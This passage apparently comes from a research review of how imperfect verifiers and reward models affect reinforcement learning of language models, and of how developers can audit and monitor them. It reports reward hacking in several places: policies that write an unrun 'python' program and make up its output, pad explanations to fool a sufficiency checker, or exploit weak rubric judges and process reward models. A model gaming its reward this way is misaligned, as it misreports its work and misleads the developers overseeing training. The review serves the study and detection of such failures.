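| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
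| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Random errors mostly caused delay. However, when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's right answers, OLMo had not caught up by the end of training. Rejecting a common format did little harm because the models learned to avoid that format. Even a verifier that rejected every English answer only delayed Qwen's training, because Qwen switched to Chinese.

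When the verifier accepted near misses, the policy's accuracy plateaued. By about step 50, the verifier accepted nearly every wrong answer the policy gave, so the rewards within most groups were equal and the policy stopped learning. Final accuracy was 64% to 69%, which is a modest gain because Qwen could already solve 53.3% of the problems before training with less random sampling.

The two keywords had very different effects because they came with different habits of answering. A model that opened with "Certainly" usually went on to do the arithmetic properly, whereas a model rewarded for "python" wrote a program, did not run it, and made up the output. Training reinforced this second habit until the model had almost stopped solving the problems.

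Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to outputs containing the trigger. They tested this measure by training OLMo with 51 three-word trigger phrases, including these four.

| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
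| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that correlated with good solutions led to plateaus. Among phrases that correlated with bad solutions, common ones caused collapse, while rare ones disappeared before the policy could learn to exploit them. "Reason step by" had almost the same conditional advantage as "Let me verify" but was twice as common. With "reason step by", the model learned to repeat the prompt, which contained the phrase, and stopped giving answers.

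The verifier's initial false positive rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed training. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true answer halved the number accepted compared with accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided error pushed the model towards answers that were systematically too high or too low.

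The same error can affect different policies differently. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so that trigger had no effect. Accepting near misses only caused plateaus in the other models, but it made this one collapse at every tolerance except the strictest. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model was already good at getting nearly correct answers, so rewarding them put little pressure on it to improve.

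With a perfect verifier at every tenth training step, most runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required one at every second step. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

The overall pattern also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the experimenters used only one arithmetic task with artificial errors, because they could measure everything in it. Real verifiers can make several kinds of error at once.

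### Training against an exact oracle

Arunkumar and colleagues used more realistic errors in their access-control task, where a program can compute the true reward exactly. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and whether the message contains credentials, which gives 124,416 possible requests. For each request, the program finds every smallest set of features that settles the decision. An explanation earns a high reward if it cites the features in such a set and few irrelevant ones.

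They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps against each of several verifiers, while the exact program also scored every rollout. The model started with a true reward of 0.731 on rule sets not used in training. The table gives the final true reward, with two values where they ran the training twice. The signed gap and selection error come from a separate test on prepared explanations.

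| Training verifier | Signed gap | Selection error | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency: do the cited features settle the decision? | +0.185 | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall: does it cite the true reasons? | +0.052 | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | +0.163 | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | −0.060 | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
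| One access rule missing | −0.083 | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Cannot tell related features apart | +0.020 | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | −0.067 | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier is the clearest case of overconfidence hiding a failure. Citing an irrelevant feature never lowers its score, so the model learned to cite nearly everything. At the end of the first run, the verifier's average score on held-out requests was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, of which only three mattered. It scored 1.00 with the verifier and 0.55 with the exact program. The explanations also got slightly shorter during training, so a length check would not have caught the padding.

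The recall verifier failed in the same way, but the decision-only verifier failed differently. Nearly every rollout contained the right decision and earned full reward, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The verifier's score stayed at 1.00 while the true reward drifted slightly below its starting value.

Overconfidence alone need not do harm, and in the case of the language-model judge it did not appear to. At the start of training, the judge gave the model's explanations an average of 0.884, when their true reward was 0.731. Arunkumar and colleagues expected the model to exploit this overconfidence, but the model finished at 0.865, about level with the two exact runs. The judge's selection error was only 0.090, so it usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO-style training depends mainly on that ranking.

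The judge's signed gap depended on what it was scoring. On the prepared explanations, the gap was −0.067, meaning the judge's scores were slightly too low. These results come from only one training run, and the judge only identified which features an explanation cited, while a formula did the rest of the scoring. A judge that had to assess quality by itself might be easier to exploit.

Miscalibration was also harmless with the verifier that was missing a rule. By the end of training its scores were 0.31 to 0.38 too low, rather than too high, but the model did as well as it did with the exact program.

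Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that overconfident verifiers do more damage than underconfident ones. They fit the loss in true reward, compared with exact training, as

$$\text{loss} \approx \beta \times \text{selection error} \times \text{share of steps with an update},$$

and find that $\beta$ is 2.3 times larger for verifiers with a positive signed gap. The last factor matters a great deal to this result. The sufficiency verifier and the one that misread 15% of features had similar selection errors, and the losses were also similar, at 0.20 to 0.23 and 0.19 to 0.22. The overconfident verifier looks worse in the formula because it did the same damage in fewer updates.

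For a developer, the more important difference is probably how visible the failure is. The sufficiency run looked like a success, whereas the verifier that misread features reported scores below the true reward, which made its run look even worse than it was.

They then repeated the experiments with different software, a second model and several other changes. Training against the sufficiency verifier reduced the true reward in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven. But the losses were between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. They tested several possible reasons for the smaller effect, including the number of trainable parameters, numerical precision and longer training, but none explained it. As they had predicted, the second model, Phi-3.5-mini, lost more from a stronger start (0.087) than from a weak one (almost nothing), so a policy may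 need some competence before it can exploit a verifier.

The values of $\beta$ did not replicate either. Overconfident verifiers again had the larger value, by a factor of 3.2, but the 95% interval is 1.0 to 10.5. The study is therefore good evidence that selection error on the relevant outputs matters, but not that anyone can calculate the damage in advance.

The training algorithm also affected the results. In an earlier setup that did not limit the size of updates, a run against the verifier that misread 15% of features fell to a true reward of 0.08, but one run against the exact program also fell, to 0.40. A collapse during training therefore does not prove that the verifier caused it.

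### PRMs as training rewards

A policy can exploit a PRM in more ways than it can exploit an answer checker, because a PRM's scores depend on how every step is written. Gupta and Joshi report two experiments in which a policy exploited a PRM.

Agrawal and colleagues rewarded a policy with a process reward model's score instead of checking the policy's final answers. The reward rose while accuracy declined. For example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

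In an experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, rephrasing the trained policy's responses removed much of its gain in reward. Their PRM had resisted deliberate attempts to fool it before training, but the policy still learned to exploit its weaknesses during ordinary reinforcement learning. Resistance to such attempts is therefore weak evidence that a PRM is safe to train against.

Agrawal and colleagues avoided the problem by using the PRM only when every rollout in a group had failed the answer check. The checker gives all rollouts in such a group the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them, and even a rough ranking of the failures could help. This restriction also limits the damage from PRM errors, because the PRM can't rank a rejected answer above an accepted one in the same group.

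Training on PRM scores can improve a policy. Wang and colleagues' policy gained 6 points on GSM8K when they trained it with *Math-Shepherd*. Training can also fail when the scores are not overconfident. Setlur and colleagues' policy learned to rephrase questions even though its rewards were accurate success probabilities.

None of these results includes the PRM's calibration before and after training. They show that policies can exploit PRMs, but not how much of the damage recalibration would prevent.

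### How much noise training can tolerate

Two papers from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about imperfect rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and randomly flipped some of the unit-test results. In their main experiment, each flip reversed the results for a whole group of rollouts.

With clean rewards, the model's average score on held-out problems was 0.890. Flipping up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one point, and flipping 30% lowered it by about two. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40% and above, performance fell substantially.

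Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise because it turns every advantage $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $\varepsilon$, the average advantage is

$$(1-\varepsilon)A - \varepsilon A = (1-2\varepsilon)A .$$

The update therefore points in the right direction on average as long as fewer than half the groups are reversed. The factor $1 - 2\varepsilon$ equals $J$ when both error rates are $\varepsilon$. Flipping individual rollouts instead scrambles the ranking within a group. At a 10% flip rate, the best score was 0.864 with individual rollouts flipped and 0.891 with whole groups flipped, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards. The 0.864 figure comes from only two runs.

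Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with wrong answers in the answer key. They took these answers from the model's own mistakes and removed any that turned out to be right. When every answer in the key was wrong, accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with a clean key. Rewarding the model merely for putting its answer in a box gave about the same accuracy as the all-wrong key. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

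One objection to modelling verifier errors as random reward flips is that a rule-based verifier usually makes the same mistake every time. A random flip can reward a wrong answer in one epoch and penalise it in the next, so its effects partly cancel, whereas an error in the answer key rewards the same wrong answer whenever the question comes up.

On a question whose key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer, so $\rho^- = 1$ and $J = -\rho^+$. $J$ is therefore negative whenever the policy sometimes gives the answer in the key, which it often did in this experiment because the wrong answers in the key were its own. The average reward during training was about two and a half times as high with the wrong key as with the clean one. A correction designed for random errors did not help, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates.

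The kind of error therefore explains much of the disagreement, but the papers also disagree less than their titles suggest. A loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers is well within Plesner and colleagues' uncertainty. At high error rates, random flips can be worse than wrong answers in the key. Flipping half the groups leaves no signal about correctness, while a key with half its answers wrong still gives accurate rewards on the other half. With such a key, every training method that Zhu and Kang tried ended 3 to 7 points below ordinary GRPO with a clean key. The two papers also used different tasks and models, so comparing their losses directly would be unreliable.

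One of Zhu and Kang's results fits neither the theory nor this explanation. When they replaced the key with random whole numbers, almost no answer matched, so $J$ was close to zero and the policy should have drifted without getting better or worse. Instead, its accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below its starting level. Rare chance matches may have caused the drop, because a single accepted answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.9, however bad it is.

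One experiment by Plesner and colleagues suggests that training may not tolerate persistent biases, and they do not claim that it does. They replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but more of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong. Each judge was used in only one run, and the judges scored different problems from the held-out tests. Still, the result looks much like the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues described, and the loss was far larger than from flipping 30% of the groups at random.

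## Monitoring the gap between verifier scores and ground truth

In many of the failed training runs described so far, the verifier's reward stayed high or kept rising. The experimenters noticed the failure only because they also had an exact program, a hidden test suite or a clean answer key. A developer training against a fallible verifier can get a similar warning by comparing the verifier's scores with ground truth during training.

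At regular checkpoints, say every 25 or 50 training steps, the current policy answers a sample of problems and the verifier scores the answers. An audit, which is a slower but more reliable check such as expert review or a much larger test suite, then determines the ground-truth return of some or all of the answers.

The answers used to test a verifier have to come from the current policy because the verifier's errors change as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a fixed PRM was accurate at first but gradually got worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as the policy trained. The experimenters also kept updating other PRMs on the policy's latest solutions, labelled by an answer check, and these became more accurate. A test on a fixed set of old solutions could have missed the fixed PRM's decline.

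### Four measures

Suppose a developer audits 1,000 answers early in training and another 1,000 later.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 400 | 420 |
| Right answers accepted | 380 | 400 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 | 200 |
| Mean verifier reward | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Signed gap | +0.01 | +0.18 |
| Wrong share of accepted answers | 7% | 33% |

The verifier's reward rose by 19 points while the policy's real success rate rose by 2, so the signed gap (reward minus success rate) grew by 17 points. The gap's trend matters more than its level, because adding the same constant to every reward does not change GRPO's advantages.

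The signed gap misses errors that cancel. A verifier that rejects 100 of 500 correct answers and accepts 100 of 500 incorrect ones has a gap of zero, although 20% of the answers it accepts are incorrect. Tracking the percentage of accepted answers that are incorrect reveals these false positives.

For verifiers with graded scores, comparing the mean score with accuracy in each score band shows where the verifier is overconfident. If 900 answers have calibrated scores and another 100 score 0.95 but are right only 55% of the time, the overall gap between mean score and accuracy is just +0.04. Best-of-N would still be badly affected, because it returns answers from the top band.

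Selection error, measured among answers to the same problem, shows whether the verifier is pushing the policy in the wrong direction. It can reveal a harmful verifier even when the signed gap is zero or negative. Measuring it requires at least two audited answers per problem.

### What the training record cannot show

Audits cost money, but Moya and colleagues prove that a training run's own logs do not, in general, reveal the same errors. This holds even when the logs contain every prompt, answer and verdict, the policy's parameters and gradients, and anything one can compute from these. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so it can err only by accepting incorrect ones.

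The proof compares two possible worlds with the same verifier, starting policy, training procedure and random draws. In one, every accepted answer is right, and in the other, some are wrong.

1. Both runs start from the same policy, so they draw the same prompt and produce the same answer.
2. The verifier returns the same verdict, because it is the same program reading the same answer.
3. The update depends only on the record so far, so the two policies are still identical afterwards.
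4. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the two records never differ.

However long the record is, an alarm computed from it therefore goes off in both worlds or in neither. If the alarm is randomized, its probability of detecting real errors equals its probability of a false alarm.

Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong is not enough to identify them. The record would be the same if the correct accepted answers were wrong and the wrong ones were correct. A training change that removes errors in one case would remove correct answers in the other. So no method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct answers.

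This also applies to the usual penalty on KL divergence. If $K$ is the policy's divergence from the reference model, the policy's probability of an accepted error can differ from the reference model's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. At $K = 0.02$ the bound is 10 percentage points. At $K = 2$ it reaches 100 points and no longer limits the change.

The detection result requires weaker assumptions than the condition that Moya and colleagues derived for the growth of false positives. It does not need exact gradients, because the argument applies to any training procedure that gets information about correctness only from the verifier. Letting the verifier reject some correct answers would not make detection possible, since that only adds more possibilities for which answers are correct.

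The assumption that any accepted answer might be right or wrong is less realistic, because people usually know something about what a correct answer looks like. A programmer who sees in the logs that a program merely prints the expected outputs knows it is wrong, even though it passed the unit tests. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge can rule out some of the possible worlds. The logs are therefore still worth reading, but a reader who judges the answers in them is adding new information about correctness, so the reading is a kind of audit. A sudden jump in reward is also a good reason to look more closely, though real progress could cause the same jump.

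### How many audits are enough

To estimate an error rate $p$ to within $d$ with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

random audits. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points, that is about 456.

If $n$ audits find no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about $3/n$. For 300 audits the bound is about 1%, because with a true error rate of 1%, the chance of finding no errors is $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%.

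Detecting a change in the error rate takes more audits than estimating the rate at one checkpoint. If the rate rises from 5% to 8% between two checkpoints with 456 audits each, the observed difference has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the rise could easily be mistaken for noise. Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. If 20 checkpoints are tested on independent samples, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Requiring two alarms in a row or using a stricter threshold reduces that chance.

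Spreading the audits over many problems also makes the estimate more precise. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 among eight rollouts of the same problem. With a correlation of $r$ and $m$ rollouts per problem, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)r$, which is 4.7 here. Auditing eight rollouts from each of 57 problems, 456 in total, therefore gives only about the same precision as 97 independent audits. Measuring selection error requires several answers per problem, so auditing two per problem is a reasonable compromise.

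A developer can estimate the signed gap with fewer audits than the success rate, for the same precision, by averaging the difference between score and return on each audited answer. For example, if a verifier gives the wrong verdict on 5% of answers and the policy is right half the time, the standard error with 456 audits is about 0.010 for the gap and 0.023 for the success rate.

Random audits can miss the high-scoring answers that matter most for selection. A developer can oversample these answers, then correct for the oversampling by weighting each audited answer by one over its probability of being chosen for the audit.

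| Score | Answers | Audited | Found right | Weight | Estimated right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 1,000 | 300 | 240 | 3.33 | 800 |
| 0.9 or below | 9,000 | 90 | 18 | 100 | 1,800 |

With weighting, an estimated 2,600 of the 10,000 answers, or 26%, are right. Without it, the estimate would be 66%. Compared with choosing the same 390 audits at random, oversampling the top band cuts that band's standard error from about 6 points to about 2. But it raises the standard error of the overall rate from about 2 points to about 4, because each audited low-scoring answer now represents 100 answers.

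Every answer needs some chance of being audited, because weighting cannot correct for a group that nobody checks. For example, auditing only accepted answers misses all false negatives, which makes the signed gap look larger than it is.

### Rubric rewards under a weak judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) describes how a team at Scale AI checked its graders before and during training. The team first compared several candidate judges with a panel of three frontier models, which stood in for ground truth, on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They then chose a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The strong judge is much more expensive to run, which they give as one reason weak judges remain common.

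Gupta and Joshi list the weak judge's medical error rates as 10.3% and 6.8%. But these figures add up to 100% with the 82.9% of criteria on which the judge and the panel agreed, so they are shares of all criteria, and the true error rates must both be higher.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against each judge and tested it on 300 held-out prompts per subject every 25 steps. They tracked the average rewards and the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the last checkpoint. They counted a new acceptance as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

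| Training judge | Medical, wrong share of new credit | Science, wrong share of new credit |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge's high starting values could come from noise rather than from the policy exploiting it from the outset. A noisy judge's verdicts on some criteria change at every checkpoint, and many of the new acceptances will be mistakes. The share would also rise if real improvement stopped while this noise continued. The average rewards are better evidence of exploitation, because the weak judge's reward rose sharply while the panel's levelled off.

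An outside test, HealthBench, supports the same conclusion. On its medical conversations, which are graded with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Each combination of judge and subject was run only once with this model, but 14- and 32-billion-parameter models trained with the weak medical judge showed much the same rise in wrong credit.

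Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that takes less compute and uses neither the training judge nor the panel. The policy writes ten answers to a prompt with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers are when the policy cannot see the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. Within each of the four main runs, this signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it gave no reason to stop much earlier.

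This signal is consistent with the proof about training records, even though one can compute it from the policy and the rubric alone. The proof rules out a guarantee, and the signal doesn't provide one, because it works only if the policy writes better answers when it sees the rubric. It could fail if the policy misread the rubric in the same way as the judge.

Comparing judges that share a rubric cannot reveal a flaw in the rubric. After training with the strong medical judge, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

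Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. Criteria met by including something carried 90% of the weight, so the policy could raise its score by adding material. HealthBench probably has some of the same weakness, because such criteria carry 76% of its weight. The ground truth used for monitoring should therefore include some judgements of overall quality made without the rubric.

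### A verifier that did well before training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with a two-stage verifier. A rule-based checker ran first, and a small language model then rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected. They also fine-tuned this small model to judge more accurately. On the rechecked answers, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, and lowered the share of its accepted answers that were wrong from 32% to 27%.

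At each saved checkpoint, they had the policy answer 1,000 sampled training problems and used GPT-4o's verdicts as the ground truth. On 200 answers, those verdicts had agreed closely with two human annotators. Near step 450, the fine-tuned verifier's reward rose sharply above the GPT-4o reward. Accuracy on the test benchmarks dropped, and training eventually collapsed. The reward from the verifier without fine-tuning stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout.

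The tests before training had therefore favoured the verifier that failed. They used answers from other models, which did not include the wrong answers the policy later learned to produce. A single comparison at the start of training would also have missed the failure, because the reward was sound for hundreds of steps before it diverged.

### Checking critics against returns

Developers can also monitor PPO's critic, a second network that predicts the return from each prefix. PPO subtracts this prediction from the actual return. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, partly because critics' value estimates were unreliable.

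When the only reward is 0 or 1 at the end, the critic's target is the current policy's success probability. *TPPO* (2026) points out that this target moves whenever the policy changes. A critic that lags behind will underestimate an improving policy and overestimate a deteriorating one.

Computing a critic's signed gap requires no audits because every training rollout comes with a return. That return is the verifier's reward, so the gap can show that the critic disagrees with the verifier, but not that the verifier is wrong. For example, if the verifier accepts every answer, a critic that always predicts 1 has a signed gap of zero.

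Suppose the true success probability is 0.5 and the critic predicts 0.9. A successful rollout then gets an advantage of 0.1 instead of 0.5, and a failed one gets −0.9 instead of −0.5. If the advantage uses the full return, the update still points in the right direction on average but is noisier.

Overestimation does more harm when training uses bootstrapping, which replaces part of the observed return with the critic's prediction for a later prefix. A step that leads to an overrated prefix then gets too much credit. Bootstrapping typically makes updates less noisy, but *To Critic Or Not To Critic* notes that it also lets the critic's errors bias them.

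*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a related failure. A PRM learned from 10,000 rollouts to predict the return after each action, and the policy was trained on the PRM's rankings of responses. The PRM's score on validation tasks kept rising while the real success rate peaked and then fell.

A common measure of a critic is explained variance. With $G$ for the return and $V$ for the prediction, it is

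$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G - V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)} .$$

Explained variance cannot detect constant overestimation, because adding a constant to every prediction does not change the variance of $G - V$. Suppose half the prefixes succeed 50% of the time and half 10% of the time. A perfect critic predicts 0.5 and 0.1 and has an explained variance of 0.19. A critic that predicts 0.9 and 0.5 has the same explained variance, although its signed gap is +0.40.

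In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the sign of explained variance to decide whether to trust the critic. They prove that explained variance is positive exactly when the critic's errors vary less than the true values do. If it is zero or negative, their method replaces the critic's predictions with the mean return of the batch. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, explained variance stayed low for roughly the first 150 steps of PPO training, and learning was slow and unstable during that time.

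The method solved 60% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 31% for PPO and 16% for GRPO. On competition mathematics it reached 41.6%, compared with 37.3% for PPO and 37.9% for GRPO. The mathematics test had only 32 problems, so this difference is weak evidence.

Their guarantee covers the variance of the advantages, but a constant error changes neither that variance nor explained variance. In the example with a signed gap of +0.40, the rule would keep the critic, and the mean squared advantage would be 0.33, compared with 0.21 using the batch mean. Tracking the signed gap alongside explained variance would catch this case.

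A critic can also pass both tests and still be uninformative about individual steps. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes critics whose predictions don't track changes in the probability of success within a response. Such a critic can still have the right average and positive explained variance across problems if it can distinguish easy problems from hard ones. *TPPO* tests for this by sampling extra continuations from selected points in a response to estimate how the success probability changes between them.

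### After an alarm

An alarm means that the gap between the verifier and the ground truth has grown, and either could be wrong. Reading a sample of the disagreements helps show which one is wrong and may show what to fix. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 cases of wrongly awarded credit, and in a third of them the answer met only some of a criterion's several requirements. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake as the weak one, but about a seventh as many.

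The developer can also return to a checkpoint from before the gap opened. In Huang and colleagues' failed run, the best checkpoint averaged 58.1% over six benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the run without fine-tuning, so stopping in time would have lost little performance. Resuming from that checkpoint with an unchanged verifier would risk the same failure, so the next step is to choose a repair that fits the verifier's error. The table lists repairs from studies that Gupta and Joshi cite.

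| What the audits reveal | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests that accept wrong programs | Repair the worst test suites | Repairing 18 suites removed about half of the false positives |
| Rules that reject correct answers | Send rejected answers to a small second verifier | Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 2.8 points, with 6% more time per step |
| A judge that accepts a recurring kind of bad answer | Fine-tune it on known examples | This prevented all eight collapses, but new searches found other bad answers that it accepted 9% to 31% of the time |

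A more accurate verifier may improve the trained policy less than expected. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier that was far more accurate in static tests improved the policy by only 0.8 points. They found only seven studies that had tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

Moya and colleagues instead use audit results to correct the training update itself. Let $g$ be the direction that makes accepted answers more probable, and $h$ the direction that makes accepted errors more probable, estimated from audits. Their method subtracts a multiple of

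$$v = h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g$$

from the update. Removing the part of $h$ that lies along $g$ leaves the growth in acceptance unchanged to first order. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, any probability that the correction takes from accepted errors then goes to correct answers.

A strong enough correction provably makes accepted errors less common and correct answers more common. The share of accepted answers that are wrong eventually falls to at most $D/(4\lambda\kappa)$, where $D$ bounds the verifier's push towards errors, $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction and $\kappa$ measures its effectiveness. With $D = 0.4$ and $\lambda\kappa = 1$, this bound is 10%. The proof requires that audits cover all the accepted errors the policy produces and that the correction stays effective throughout training.

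They tested the method on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last pair but errors in the earlier pairs, so copying the hint earned full reward. Each row after the first gives the mean of five runs.

| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
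|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO with correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

When Moya and colleagues audited a quarter of accepted answers, a run needed only 72 audits on average. They gave each audited error four times the weight to account for the answers they didn't audit. The correction could also take effect when every answer in a group had the same reward and GRPO alone made no update.

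The audits seem to matter more than the projection in the formula. Subtracting $h$ directly gave slightly higher final accuracy than the projection at every audit rate, with 96.1% correct when a quarter of the answers were audited. With full auditing, the projection had 85% correct after five rounds, compared with 66% for direct subtraction.

Audits could find this problem easily because a single kind of error made up 39% of the answers from the start. If only 1% of accepted answers were wrong, 72 audits would find no errors about half the time. Finding rare and varied errors would take many more audits, or a good guess about where to look.

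Audits used to correct training are also no longer an independent test of it, because the policy may learn to make mistakes that the auditors overlook. The developer therefore needs to keep some audits out of training, preferably ones that use a different kind of check.

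## When the ground truth is wrong or missing

The answer key, test suite or expert that an audit relies on can also be wrong, and many tasks have no such reference.

### Three causes of a disagreement

When a verifier accepts an answer that the answer key rejects, the verifier may have missed a mistake, or the key may be wrong, for example because it lists only one of two valid answers. The task may also be so badly specified that both verdicts are defensible. Retraining the verifier helps if it missed a mistake. If the key is wrong, retraining teaches the verifier to reproduce the key's errors, and if the task is ambiguous, someone has to rewrite it.

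Even careful readers can disagree when a task is poorly specified. *Fyan* (2026), which concerns translating mathematical texts into formal language, describes a statement that omits the finite-dimension assumption its source textbook makes throughout. Experts read the assumption in and accepted the translation, but an automated audit rejected it because the assumption was not in the text. The disagreement was over whether a translator may rely on unstated assumptions, so neither verdict need involve a mathematical mistake.

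Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *CompassVerifier* that a verifier should normally accept any formula equivalent to the reference answer, but should reject an unsimplified one if the question asks for a simplified expression. They also label answers "invalid" when nobody could fairly mark them right or wrong, for instance because the question was ambiguous, the reference answer was wrong or the output stopped midway. About 7% of their test set has this label.

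Formal proof checkers do not remove the problem, because Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement matches the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 possible faults, including statements that are trivially true or impossible to prove. *LeanPRM* sorts errors in proofs into ten classes, four of which cover errors in the translation into Lean rather than in the mathematics. When Claude Opus 5 judged a sample without seeing the labels, it found an error in only 27 of the 47 cases labelled incorrect. Opus may have missed some errors, but translation failures could explain many of the other 20.

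### Answer keys and the programs that apply them

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of the answers rejected by a rule-based checker are correct. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, and the checker rejected about 226,000 answers that had the required format. Two language models then compared each rejected answer with the answer key, and both accepted 87,000 of them (38.5%). Xu and colleagues read 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. The most common cause of false rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

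The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it is not the false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. If a checker accepts 700 of 1,000 answers, all correct, and 38.5% of the 300 it rejects are also correct, it has rejected about 116 of 816 correct answers, a false negative rate of 14%. The rate can still be high in training. When Xu and colleagues trained policies on 5,000 hard problems, about 20% of all rollouts were correct answers that the checker rejected.

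A checker can sometimes be tested without human labels. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any checker that rejects a rewrite has made a mistake. Four common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were different settings of the same library, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the cases. With the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

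One of the checkers also accepted wrong answers because it allows a relative error of one in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was at least 10,000 and none when the reference was smaller. Its average error rate on these answers, 16%, therefore depends on how many of the test's reference answers are that large.

Real answers do not contain these rewrites in equal numbers, so Xin's range does not give the error rate of any particular training run. The range still means that readers cannot compare accuracy figures from two papers unless both name the checker and its settings.

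Answer keys can also be incomplete. Zhu and Kang checked 20 answers from a published set of supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were correct. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and removed any "wrong" answer that matched. This and a second check for equivalent forms removed 16.4% of the set. A false entry in GPT-5 Pro's list would only make them discard a usable problem, but a missing entry could leave a correct answer in the set. To check for such leftovers, they read 100 of the remaining answers and found none that were correct, which puts the error rate below about 3%.

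### Tests and step labels

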